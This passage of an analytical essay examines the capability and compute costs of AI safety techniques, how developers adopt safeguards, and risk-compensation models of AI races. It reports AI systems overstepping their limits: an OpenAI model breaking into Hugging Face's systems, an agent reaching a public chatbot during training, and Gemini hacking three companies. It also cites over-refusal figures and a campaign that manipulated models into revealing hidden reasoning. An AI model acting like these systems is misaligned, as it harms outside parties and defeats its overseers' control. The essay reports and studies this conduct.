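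The most serious objection is to the fourth premise. Making today's models more useful may do nothing to make later systems less dangerous. RLHF teaches a model to avoid answers that raters recognise as bad, which is little help against harm they can't recognise. RLHF can also make AI more profitable and so attract money for building more powerful systems. Even if safety work improves every current product, a dangerous superhuman system might be much easier to build than a safe one.

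Defenders of RLHF mostly accept this criticism and say they want better techniques. They add that current models would help more people build weapons if nobody had trained them to refuse. They also argue that powerful systems are coming anyway, so the fair comparison is with an equally fast race that lacks the technique. This last argument depends heavily on its premise. A technique that makes AI more profitable may speed up the race, and developers may also respond to a safer system by taking more risks with it.

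A more abstract version of the objection is that an agent pursuing one goal can't get better at it by also giving weight to a second. Defenders reply that designers could make other people's welfare part of the agent's goal. That removes the conflict within the agent, but its owner still faces one. A trading program that gives weight to other people's losses will usually make less money than one that doesn't, unless its reputation for fairness brings it better deals.

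The negative-tax argument therefore explains why developers adopt a technique better than it shows that the technique makes AI safer. If a technique spreads because it improves products, developers would have adopted it whether or not it lowered the risk of a disaster, so its popularity is not evidence that it lowered that risk.

### What safety training costs in reasoning

Measurements of the tax go back at least to 2022, when OpenAI described InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to Canale, RLHF made the model worse at some standard language tasks, and mixing in some of the original kind of training greatly reduced the loss. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with finding that RLHF also harmed translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models was the best remedy they tested,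 but some loss remained.

More recent work focuses on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained the reasoning model s1.1-32B on 1,000 examples of harmful questions from one of two datasets. DirectRefusal follows each question with a short, fixed thought and a refusal, while SafeChain has the model reason at length before it responds.

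| | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal lowered the model's accuracy by 30.9 points and left it worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered accuracy by only 7.1 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of the harmful questions. The two losses are hard to compare because the techniques made the model safer by different amounts. Canale proposes comparing losses at a fixed level of safety, for example by measuring how much capability a model has lost when its rate of harmful answers falls to an agreed target.

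Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, report almost no loss of reasoning with a method that trains a model on safety and reasoning together. At each step of training, the method calculates one adjustment that would improve safety, g_s, and another that would improve reasoning, g_r. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the safety adjustment:

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0,\ g_s \cdot g_r)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

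Suppose a model had only two adjustable numbers, and the training step for reasoning was (1, 0) while the step for safety was (−1, 2). The −1 would undo the reasoning step, so the method changes the safety step to (0, 2). The model keeps its reasoning ability but makes slightly less progress on safety in that step. The guarantee holds approximately for small steps and covers only the kinds of reasoning in the training data.

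Sun and colleagues tried the method on models of several sizes. The 7-billion-parameter model's average safety score rose from 44 to 93 percent, while its average on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. The same five-test average rose by 1.4 points for a smaller model and by 0.5 points for a larger one. One of the five tests is a mathematics competition with 30 problems, so one more correct answer on it raises the average by about 0.7 points. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, lost 1.3 points on a test of general knowledge.

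The tax may be higher than the roughly zero these figures suggest, because the earlier objection about comparisons applies here too. The method gives the model extra practice in mathematics and coding, but Sun and colleagues calculate the tax against the original model, which did not have that practice. A model given the same practice without the safety training might have done better than both.

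The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that studies of the tax measure different things and give no reason to assume that a loss of usefulness is unavoidable. That seems fair for the reasoning results, which range from a 31-point loss to a small gain depending on the data and method.

### Refusals and computing power

A model can keep its reasoning ability and still become less useful by refusing harmless requests. Sun and colleagues tested for this with questions that sound dangerous but aren't. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7 percent of them. After safety training it refused 47.7 percent, and a version with extra training on harmless questions refused 22.3 percent. The extra training also lowered the average score on two safety tests from 99 to 96 percent. The near-zero reasoning loss seems to have been measured on the version that refused 47.7 percent, because the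 safety scores reported with that loss are identical to that version's.

Ordinary customers would see far fewer refusals than this, because they seldom ask questions that sound dangerous. The best evidence on ordinary use comes from Anthropic's weapons filters, which the company calls classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about one extra refusal per 260 conversations.

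A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a version that refused 0.05 percent of real traffic, or one conversation in 2,000. Most of the saving in computing power comes from screening in two stages. A check that uses very little computation, and reuses calculations the model has already made, covers every conversation. Only suspicious conversations go on to a classifier that uses more. This cut computation to a fortieth of what an intermediate design needed, which was about 50 percent more than the previous generation. If the previous generation's overhead was still 23.7 percent, the new one would be roughly 1 percent.

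A rough calculation for the two-lab example assumes that a lab's performance is proportional to the computing power it has left after running the filter, and that relative performance decides the race, as in the ratio form. An overhead of 23.7 percent then lowers an evenly matched lab's chance of winning from 50 to 44.7 percent, a drop close to the 5 points in the example. An overhead of 1 percent lowers it by about 0.2 points, far below the limit of 2.4. If each filter cut the risk of disaster by 4 points, such a reduction in overhead would lead a selfish lab to adopt the second filter after rejecting the first. Real filters take computing power more from serving customers than from research, so the true effect on the race is probably smaller in both cases.

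### Whether some developers pay more than others

The two-lab example showed that unequal capability losses can decide which developers adopt a safety technique. Huang and colleagues provide some evidence of such differences. They gave the same safety training to three reasoning models with a common ancestor. The table shows how many points each model lost on a test of graduate-level science questions, and how SafeChain changed its rate of harmful answers.

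| Model | Loss from DirectRefusal | Loss from SafeChain | Harmful answers, before and after SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 23.2 | 7.1 | 60.4% → 30.8% |
| DeepSeek32B | 15.2 | 1.0 | 50.7% → 42.1% |
| LIMO32B | 14.6 | 8.1 | 29.5% → 30.5% |

LIMO32B lost the least capability with DirectRefusal and the most with SafeChain, which didn't make it any safer. The size of the loss depends on the match between the technique and the model. SafeChain's examples came from a model related to DeepSeek32B, and Huang and colleagues suggest that models lose less capability when trained on familiar material. However, SafeChain also made DeepSeek32B only slightly safer.

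*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested that idea by rewriting safety examples to resemble the target model's own output. Compared with training on the original examples, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2 percent with the DirectRefusal dataset and 21.2 percent with another, without making the model less safe. The model also lost more reasoning ability when the examples were less like its own writing. A developer that makes its own safety data may therefore lose less reasoning ability than a rival that uses the same data.

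Size may favour the leader as well. Canale reanalysed data on small text classifiers and found that the computing power needed to keep the attack success rate below 10 percent grew as model size to the power 0.6. A model ten times larger would need about four times as much computing power for defence, which is a smaller share of a budget that grows with the model. In a separate pilot on chat models of up to 72 billion parameters, the effort needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size, and the result for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was inconclusive. Canale makes no claim about current frontier models, and the advantage of size seemed to shrink among the largest models in the pilot.

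None of these studies set out to compare developers. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) comes closest. It is a study of languages that covers four open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. Yoon, Park and Ritter made a second version of each model with its tendency to refuse removed, then had another AI judge which version answered harmless but sensitive-sounding questions more helpfully. The more often the version without refusals wins, the more safety reduces the model's helpfulness. Averaged over three sets of English questions, that version won 50 percent of the time for Meta's Llama 3.3, 41 and 28 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen2.5, and 18 percent for Google's Gemma 3.

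These figures are not a reliable ranking of the companies. Removing the refusals also lowered the models' average scores on general tests, by 3.8 points for Gemma but only 0.4 for Llama, so Gemma's low figure may partly reflect a weaker opponent. The method also requires access to a model's internal weights, so it can't be used on closed models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude.

The study's evidence on languages is stronger and suggests that the tax depends on whom a developer serves. Across five other languages, Gemma's tax was on average 19 points higher than in English, while Llama's was almost the same. For Gemma, most of the difference disappeared on ordinary questions that didn't sound dangerous. Much of the tax arose even when neither version refused, because the judge often preferred the version without safety training for its more practical or complete advice. A company that sells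 mainly to Korean or Arabic speakers could therefore lose more by adopting the same safety training than a rival whose customers write in English.

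## What the record of adoption shows

Under the adoption condition, developers should quickly adopt profitable techniques and neglect those that mostly benefit others. The industry's record fits the first prediction well. Its record on safeguards is mixed, because companies have held back some that looked cheap and adopted others that looked expensive.

| Technique | Who gains most | Who bears the burden | Who adopted it |
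|---|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | The developer and its customers | The developer, lightly | All the leading developers |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | The developer and its customers | The developer, mostly in computing power | All the leading developers, within months |
| Text watermarks | Teachers, publishers and readers | A developer whose users dislike being identified | Google; OpenAI held back |
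| Pausing or delaying training | Everyone exposed to a disaster, including rivals | The developer that pauses | OpenAI and Anthropic, for limited periods |

### Training on human feedback

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a June 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, introduced the modern form of this technique. The researchers trained simulated robots and game-playing programs by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour. OpenAI applied the method to a commercial language model, InstructGPT, in January 2022. Anthropic published a version for a chat assistant that April, and DeepMind followed in September with a chatbot, Sparrow. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and Anthropic's Claude in March 2023. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, including a chat version that anyone could download.

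The benefit to the developer was unusually clear. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. A company that ignored the technique would have needed a much larger model to satisfy the same customers, and even that might not have been enough.

No law required any of this, so competition for customers is the obvious explanation. The dates are weaker evidence that laggards copied a leader. OpenAI and DeepMind had worked on the original research together, and several of Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, so the three companies built on shared knowledge from the start.

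### Training models to reason

Reinforcement learning for reasoning works on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. The model writes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. OpenAI released the first prominent such model, o1-preview, in September 2024. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, the Chinese company DeepSeek produced the first really capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, four months later. Anthropic and xAI introduced reasoning models in February 2025.

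Open models had taken more than a year to match the abilities of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. One likely reason for the difference is that GPT-4's advantage depended more on computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about five times as many calculations as training R1. An idea is easier to reproduce than a data centre, though two cases are too few to establish a rule.

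Rivals also learn from a successful release that the idea works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after the first runner did. It also cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months despite limited public information.

A developer can match a rival's test results without taking its customers. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. But they say two newer open models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. OpenAI's commercial advantage from reasoning may therefore have lasted much longer than four months.

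### How long an advantage lasts

Open-weight models are models whose parameters anyone can download. How far they trail the best closed models gives a rough idea of how long a leader's advantage lasts. Epoch AI measured this lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score:

1. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the open model with the highest score so far.
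2. It then looked for the most recent date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that open model.
3. It averaged the time between the two dates.

Epoch found that open models lagged by four months. Its test is lenient because it counts an open model as having caught up if the model scores higher in at least 5 percent of re-estimates made from resampled results. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

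Kimi K2.6, an open model released on 20 April 2026, shows why the choice of test matters. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). By the scores alone, it was between five and eight months behind at release.

An earlier comparison gave a slightly shorter lag, but most of the others give longer ones:

| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| Open and closed models, general ability, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
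| Open and closed models, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Open and closed models, cyber tasks, UK AI Security Institute, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open and closed models, cyber tasks, Epoch, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Chinese and American models, general ability, since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |

The first cyber figure comes from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which found a gap of 6 to 10 months in earlier internal tests. The second appears in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, and the comparison between countries is also Epoch's. The true lag in general ability is probably longer than four months. Epoch cautions that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and that closed developers do not always release their best models.

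In Gan's main scenario, a four-month lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.35, which would raise its chance of winning an otherwise even two-lab contest from 50% to about 57%. If the contest is still going when the rival catches up, the leader may keep little of that advantage. But it keeps the level effect, because the technique still makes its product better or cheaper.

### Copying and independent discovery

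The lag does not measure how long it takes to copy a technique. Epoch's essay assumes a new training run takes about three months. If so, a laggard that finished four months after the leader had only about a month to work out what the leader had done, unless it was already pursuing the same idea or had found a shortcut.

The main shortcut is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It favours developers that are behind, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. According to Epoch's essay, people have distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens (pieces of text roughly the size of a word), while the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from its interactions with Claude. Epoch guesses, with little confidence, that distillation can narrow a tenfold gap in computing power severalfold but not close it.

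The technique also helps some laggards more than others, and those with very little computing power cannot use it to catch up with the leaders. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems on a mathematics competition test. Among models trained on R1's outputs, one with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 percent, one with 7 billion solved 55.5 percent and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9 percent.

OpenAI has described a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning for use in training another model, according to Infobae's *OpenAI endurece sus reglas para impedir que rivales entrenen modelos* (2026). On 24 and 25 July 2026, more than 4,000 accounts sent 16,000 requests that fitted the campaign's pattern. The operators manipulated the model into displaying its reasoning, for example by copying encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asking the model to decipher it in another. They did not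 break the encryption itself. OpenAI then rewrote its usage policies, which since 20 November have explicitly prohibited using its models' answers to train competing systems.

The campaign is good evidence that somebody wanted to copy OpenAI's methods, but OpenAI's account doesn't show how much any competing model improved. Open publication may matter as much as extraction. According to the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), many Chinese companies needed only six months to reach roughly the level of the best open models, and some had started work on such models only after DeepSeek's success. These companies could study DeepSeek's published methods without extracting anything.

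Epoch argues in its essay that if a technique helps both sides equally, a tenfold gap in computing power stays tenfold, so laggards need techniques that help them more than the leader to narrow it. That is correct for the ratio between them. But a laggard that reaches a useful level of ability can start selling to hospitals or software companies even if the leader has moved further ahead.

### Text watermarks

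A text watermark is a statistical pattern that lets a detector recognise a model's writing. A language model usually has several plausible words to choose from at each point. In a simple scheme, a secret key marks half of all words as favoured, with a different half each time, and the model leans slightly towards the favoured ones. Ordinary writing contains about 50 percent favoured words. If a passage has T words and g of them are favoured, the detector calculates

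$$z = \frac{g - T/2}{\sqrt{T/4}}$$

With 130 favoured words out of 200, z is 4.2, and the chance of a count that high in unmarked text is less than one in 50,000. Marking text adds very little to running costs, but the developer risks losing users who don't want anyone to know they used a chatbot.

Seetharaman and Barnum reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in August 2024 that OpenAI's tool for watermarking ChatGPT's text had been ready for about a year. It was 99.9 percent effective when there was enough text. In a survey that OpenAI commissioned, people around the world supported a detection tool by four to one. But in a survey of ChatGPT users, nearly 30 percent said they would use the product less if it had watermarks and a rival's did not. OpenAI gave other reasons for its caution, saying that people could defeat the watermark by having another model reword the text, and that the tool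 might stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language.

Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind described SynthID-Text, a watermarking method that Google had put into its Gemini chatbot, in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024). They compared user ratings of nearly 20 million responses, some with the watermark and some without, and found no meaningful difference. Google also published the code, so any developer could use the method.

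OpenAI may well have had more to lose than Google by identifying AI text, because its main product is a chatbot popular with students, while Google earns most of its money from search advertising. But the evidence does not establish that OpenAI faced a higher alignment tax, because the two companies measured different things. OpenAI surveyed users about what they would do if they knew about the watermark, while Google tested whether people noticed a difference in quality. Google also offered no public detector for Gemini's text at the time, so students had little reason to fear being caught. Google's watermark might have driven away more users if every teacher had been able to check for it.

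From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide text-generating systems to mark the output in machine-readable form, with a transition period for systems already on the market. If every chatbot sold in Europe marks its output, users who dislike watermarks can't escape them by switching to another company's chatbot, which was the threat in OpenAI's survey. The rule therefore removes most of the gap effect between large commercial developers, but users determined to hide a text's origin can still download an open-weight model and run it with the watermark turned off.

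### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety policies take their rivals' actions into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the safeguards a model needs once it could help cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If another developer releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. To do so, it must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, announce the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

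The clause is based on marginal risk, the difference one company's safeguards make given what everyone else has released. In the two-lab example, an evenly matched lab would give up about 2.4 percentage points of its chance of winning for a safeguard that cut the risk of disaster by 4 points. If a rival then released an equally dangerous model without safeguards and most would-be attackers switched to it, the same safeguard might cut the risk by only 1 point, and the lab would then give up 0.6 points for it.

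Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when OpenAI published it. One worry is that each company will use another's carelessness as an excuse for its own. The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer limits this, at least on paper. If every developer followed the same rule, the least careful one could never invoke it, and the others would have to stay more careful than that one.

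But applying the rule requires some way of ranking safeguards. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the framework generally does not specify how confident OpenAI has to be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI may also be able to reach the same result without a public announcement. Under the framework, the company's safety group is to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient, and that passage does not mention an announcement.

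Unlike OpenAI's clause, which depends on how careful a rival is, Anthropic's policy depends on how far behind the rival is. Its Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pausing if its safeguards were inadequate for the models it was building. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead.

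Anthropic's revision closely resembles Armstrong's model, in which a leader takes only the safety precautions its lead allows. Such a promise is worth least in a close race, where the model predicts the greatest danger. A defender of the revision could answer that an unconditional promise was worth little if the company would have broken it under pressure, and that if only one of several evenly matched developers paused, most of the danger would remain.

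When developers match each other's pledges, one developer's restraint gives another a reason for restraint. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the commitment. If both companies carry it out, neither should lose much ground to the other. The evaluators could also reveal sooner that a developer was racing, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest.

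Anthropic is showing early signs of opening up to outside scrutiny. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the company invited METR, an AI evaluation non-profit, to examine internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A single review by invitation is much weaker than having evaluators on site with what Amodei calls "employee-like access", but it produced a finding that a company worried about appearances might have preferred to keep quiet.

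### The pauses of 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Later that month, Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI was pausing some of its frontier training and rewriting its safety rules.

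The pause was not entirely a free choice, because OpenAI had already committed in its 2025 framework to halt further development if a model reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could have changed that rule or interpreted it generously, so its decision to pause is still informative, but it made the commitment before it knew how close its rivals would be.

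The response included new monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the monitoring overhead at about 20 percent of computing power. If that applied to all of a lab's work, it would lower an evenly matched lab's chance of winning from 50 to about 45.5 percent under the ratio form. The drop is nearly twice what a selfish lab would accept for a 4-point cut in risk. Either OpenAI thought the monitoring would prevent more harm than that, the overhead applied to only part of its work, or the company had other reasons to accept it.

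In September OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, links the suspension to a series of incidents, including one in which an AI agent gained access to a public chatbot service during a training task. OpenAI says the suspension hurt its competitive position and that it acted without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. On 28 September it also halted the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

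Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would postpone pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November until January at the earliest, and would wait longer if it was dissatisfied with its progress on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that more than 100 staff were moving to safety work. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic did not have a long lead, so it seems to have shown more restraint than its February policy required.

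Gan's formula gives a rough estimate of how much a six-week delay might matter. If Anthropic had been level with a single rival and the delay postponed its arrival at the goal by the full six weeks, its chance of winning would fall from 50 to 47.4 percent. If the risk of disaster were 20 percent, the delay would have to cut it by about 4.4 percentage points to be worthwhile for purely selfish reasons. The real loss is probably smaller, because research can continue while a training run waits. There would be no loss if the rival slowed down equally.

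### Why the companies slowed down

OpenAI's decisions don't show whether its pauses were driven most by the incidents themselves, public embarrassment or the threat of regulation, because all three pressures grew in the same few weeks. The incidents are the most natural explanation because the dates fit so closely, but they also caused the embarrassment and made regulation more likely.

Comparing companies doesn't separate these explanations either. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google between July and September. Google's is the most informative because of its timing. Gemini had hacked into three companies in May, but Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*. If Google had already tightened its testing in response before the inquiry, that would suggest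 an incident can change a company's behaviour without publicity. If it acted only afterwards, reputation would be the better explanation.

Anthropic says that no particular incident prompted its delay, but its finances are relevant. It had gone public on 19 November after raising $81 billion, and its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay. If investors reward restraint, a pause has a positive level effect and may not be a sacrifice. But one day's price is poor evidence that they do, especially when the shares had been trading for less than two weeks. Investors may have reacted to other news, or concluded that Amodei's appeal for regulation would hold back Anthropic's competitors.

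Regulation had already begun to overlap with what companies describe as their own policies. In May OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework explaining how its safety practices align with California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice. The company says that some of its internal practices go beyond legal requirements. A practice that the law also requires is weak evidence of voluntary restraint, even if the company adopted it first.

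Developers of open-weight models are a useful contrast because a pause by OpenAI or Anthropic does not bind them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August that these models had closed the gap in ability but not in safety. The adoption condition roughly predicts this, but openness could explain it instead. Anyone who downloads a model can strip out its refusals, as Yoon and colleagues did, so an open developer has less to gain from training them in.

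OpenAI and Anthropic now want rules that would also bind their competitors. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes Amodei's announcement as the second part of his September call for a slowdown. Amodei proposes blocking the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Within hours, according to InfoCom, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared standards requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. They argue that such standards would let companies keep improving their models without putting more careful companies at a disadvantage.

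We would expect these proposals from companies in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would accept a restriction that it would be reluctant to adopt alone, but also from leading companies that would like rules they can already meet. The details of the thresholds could help distinguish these explanations. OpenAI suggests basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has published its own models' results. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between labs and miss improvements from reasoning. Outsiders cannot check the figures because they come from OpenAI's internal code.

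## Whether a better safety technique makes the race safer

A developer that adopts a better safety technique can carry out its existing plans at lower risk, or it can use the technique to build and release a more powerful system. The second response, called risk compensation, can be strong enough to leave the industry as dangerous as before, even if every developer adopts the technique.

### How developers spend a safety gain

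Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, offer an interactive model of this problem. Modeling Cooperation, a group that helped build the app, introduces it with a puzzle. Researchers discover how to align many AI systems at little cost to performance, and they tell every company. Several years later, the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as they were before. The model explains this in four steps:

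1. For each level of safety, there is a maximum level of performance that a developer can achieve. These best combinations form a frontier, like the one between risk and return in investing.
2. Each developer picks a point on the frontier, weighing the benefits of a more capable system against a higher risk of disaster.
3. A breakthrough moves the frontier, so that a system with the same performance is now safer.
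4. Developers can now afford riskier designs, and competition pushes them towards higher performance. They give back some or all of the added safety.

A small contest shows how the whole gain can disappear. Suppose two developers choose their performance, p₁ and p₂, and win a prize of 1 according to the ratio form. Let S measure how good the available safety techniques are. The first developer's expected payoff is

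$$U_1 = \frac{p_1}{p_1+p_2}\; e^{-(p_1+p_2)/S}$$

where the second factor is the chance that nobody causes a disaster. A small increase in p₁ raises the developer's chance of winning by a proportion of 1/p₁ − 1/(p₁ + p₂) per unit, and lowers the chance of avoiding a disaster by a proportion of 1/S. For two identical developers, these balance when each chooses a performance of S/2. If S doubles, both double their performance, and the chance of avoiding a disaster stays at 37 percent.

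Now suppose that nobody can build a system with a performance above 10.

| Quality of safety techniques (S) | Performance each developer chooses | Chance of avoiding a disaster if both stay at 5 | Chance after they respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 37% | 37% |
| 16 | 8 | 54% | 37% |
| 20 | 10 | 61% | 37% |
| 40 | 10 | 78% | 61% |
| 80 | 10 | 88% | 78% |

The first safety improvements don't make the race safer, because developers trade them for performance. Once performance reaches its limit, they can no longer do this, and further improvements make the race safer. Modeling Cooperation calls this limit the performance boundary, the point at which more performance is prohibitively expensive. Surprisingly, small safety improvements may help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies are already at the boundary, while more careful companies still have room to become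 less careful. But if a safety technique also helps researchers build more powerful systems, the boundary may move, and some risk compensation will occur even among companies already there.

Until performance reaches 10, each developer's expected payoff in the example stays at 0.18. A technique that helps both equally therefore leaves both payoffs unchanged, as predicted in step 3 of the four-step argument, but only because the developers use the whole gain to compete with each other.

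### When total risk goes up

In some versions of the model, developers respond so strongly that the breakthrough raises total risk. Modeling Cooperation considers this highly unlikely in practice because it requires two restrictive assumptions: that a particular formula decides the winner, and that the improvement works at every level of performance. If a technique protects today's models but fails on stronger ones, it gives a developer little reason to move to a stronger model, because the developer would lose the protection.

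Total risk can rise more easily if a developer was previously too worried to go ahead at all. *Notes on risk compensation* shows this with a single lab that has no rivals. Let C be the capability the lab chooses, measured by its value to the lab, and let k be how much better life without AI would be than a catastrophe. With an exponential chance of survival, the lab's expected payoff is

$$U = e^{-C/S}\,(C+k)$$

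The lab does best by choosing C = S − k, or by building nothing if S is below k. Suppose k is 10. When S is 10, the lab builds nothing and there is no danger. When S rises to 20, it chooses a capability of 10 and survives with probability 61 percent. When S is 40, it chooses 30 and survives with probability 47 percent. If the lab can't build a capability above 30, raising S past 40 reduces the danger, and the chance of survival is 74 percent when S is 100.

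Aircraft probably followed a similar path. If they still crashed as often per flight as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes in total. Once flying was common, further safety work made each flight much safer, because airlines and passengers had little to gain from flying recklessly.

Stafford and colleagues find that risk can also rise in a race between two states, each of which can deploy a powerful version of a technology or a safer, weaker one. As a simplified example of why, suppose a state gets 0 if it wins, −0.3 if it loses and −1 in a disaster. With the weaker version, it has a 40 percent chance of winning and a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster. With the powerful version, those chances are 60 percent and 20 percent. If the state neither wins nor causes a disaster, its rival wins.

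The state's expected payoff is −0.215 from the weaker version and −0.26 from the powerful one, so it deploys the weaker one. A safety technique then halves the powerful version's risk of disaster to 10 percent. This raises the state's expected payoff from the powerful version to −0.19, so the state switches to it, and the risk of disaster doubles from 5 to 10 percent. The state gains 0.025, while its rival loses 0.11. The technique would make the world safer only if it cut the powerful version's risk below 5 percent.

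The result changes when enmity is greater. If the harm to the state from losing were 0.6, it would deploy the powerful version even without the technique, so the technique would cut the risk from 20 to 10 percent. Stafford and colleagues similarly find that safety improvements are more likely to reduce risk when enmity is high. States that are already as reckless as they can be cannot offset a safety improvement by taking more risk.

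Stafford and colleagues suggest that it may sometimes be better for researchers to hold back a partial safety improvement until it is large enough to reduce risk substantially. Alternatively, researchers could work on the less powerful version of a technology, so that states have a reason to prefer it. Their example is fully autonomous weapons. Major militaries have avoided fielding them for fear of terrible mistakes, and a partial improvement might be just enough to change their minds.

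### How much of the gain developers give back

Gan's takeoff model gives a rough idea of how large the effect might be. Gan varies the safety yield, the amount of safety knowledge a month of research produces, and lets three racing labs choose their research shares again.

| Safety yield | Risk of catastrophe at the old pace | Research share after labs respond | Risk after labs respond | Gain given back |
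|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | – |
| 25 percent higher | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 50 percent higher | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| Twice as high | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

Labs speed up because a month's delay now removes less danger, while a month's lead is worth as much as before. In the last row they can't speed up any further, because they already use 95 percent of their computing power for research and Gan reserves the other 5 percent for safety.

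But less productive safety research can speed up the race too. If the yield is a quarter lower than the baseline, labs also put 95 percent of their computing power into research, and the risk rises to 89 percent. Labs then learn too little from a month's delay to justify losing their position.

Gan also considers what happens if every lab has to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power. Safety knowledge then accumulates about 1.6 times as fast, and the risk falls from 75 to 53.6 percent. But the labs also raise their research share from 50 to 75 percent, leaving nothing for customers. By Gan's equations, the risk would have fallen to about 46 percent if they had kept research at 50 percent, so the extra research cancels about a quarter of the possible reduction. A rule for all labs that also limited research would reduce the risk to 4.1 percent.

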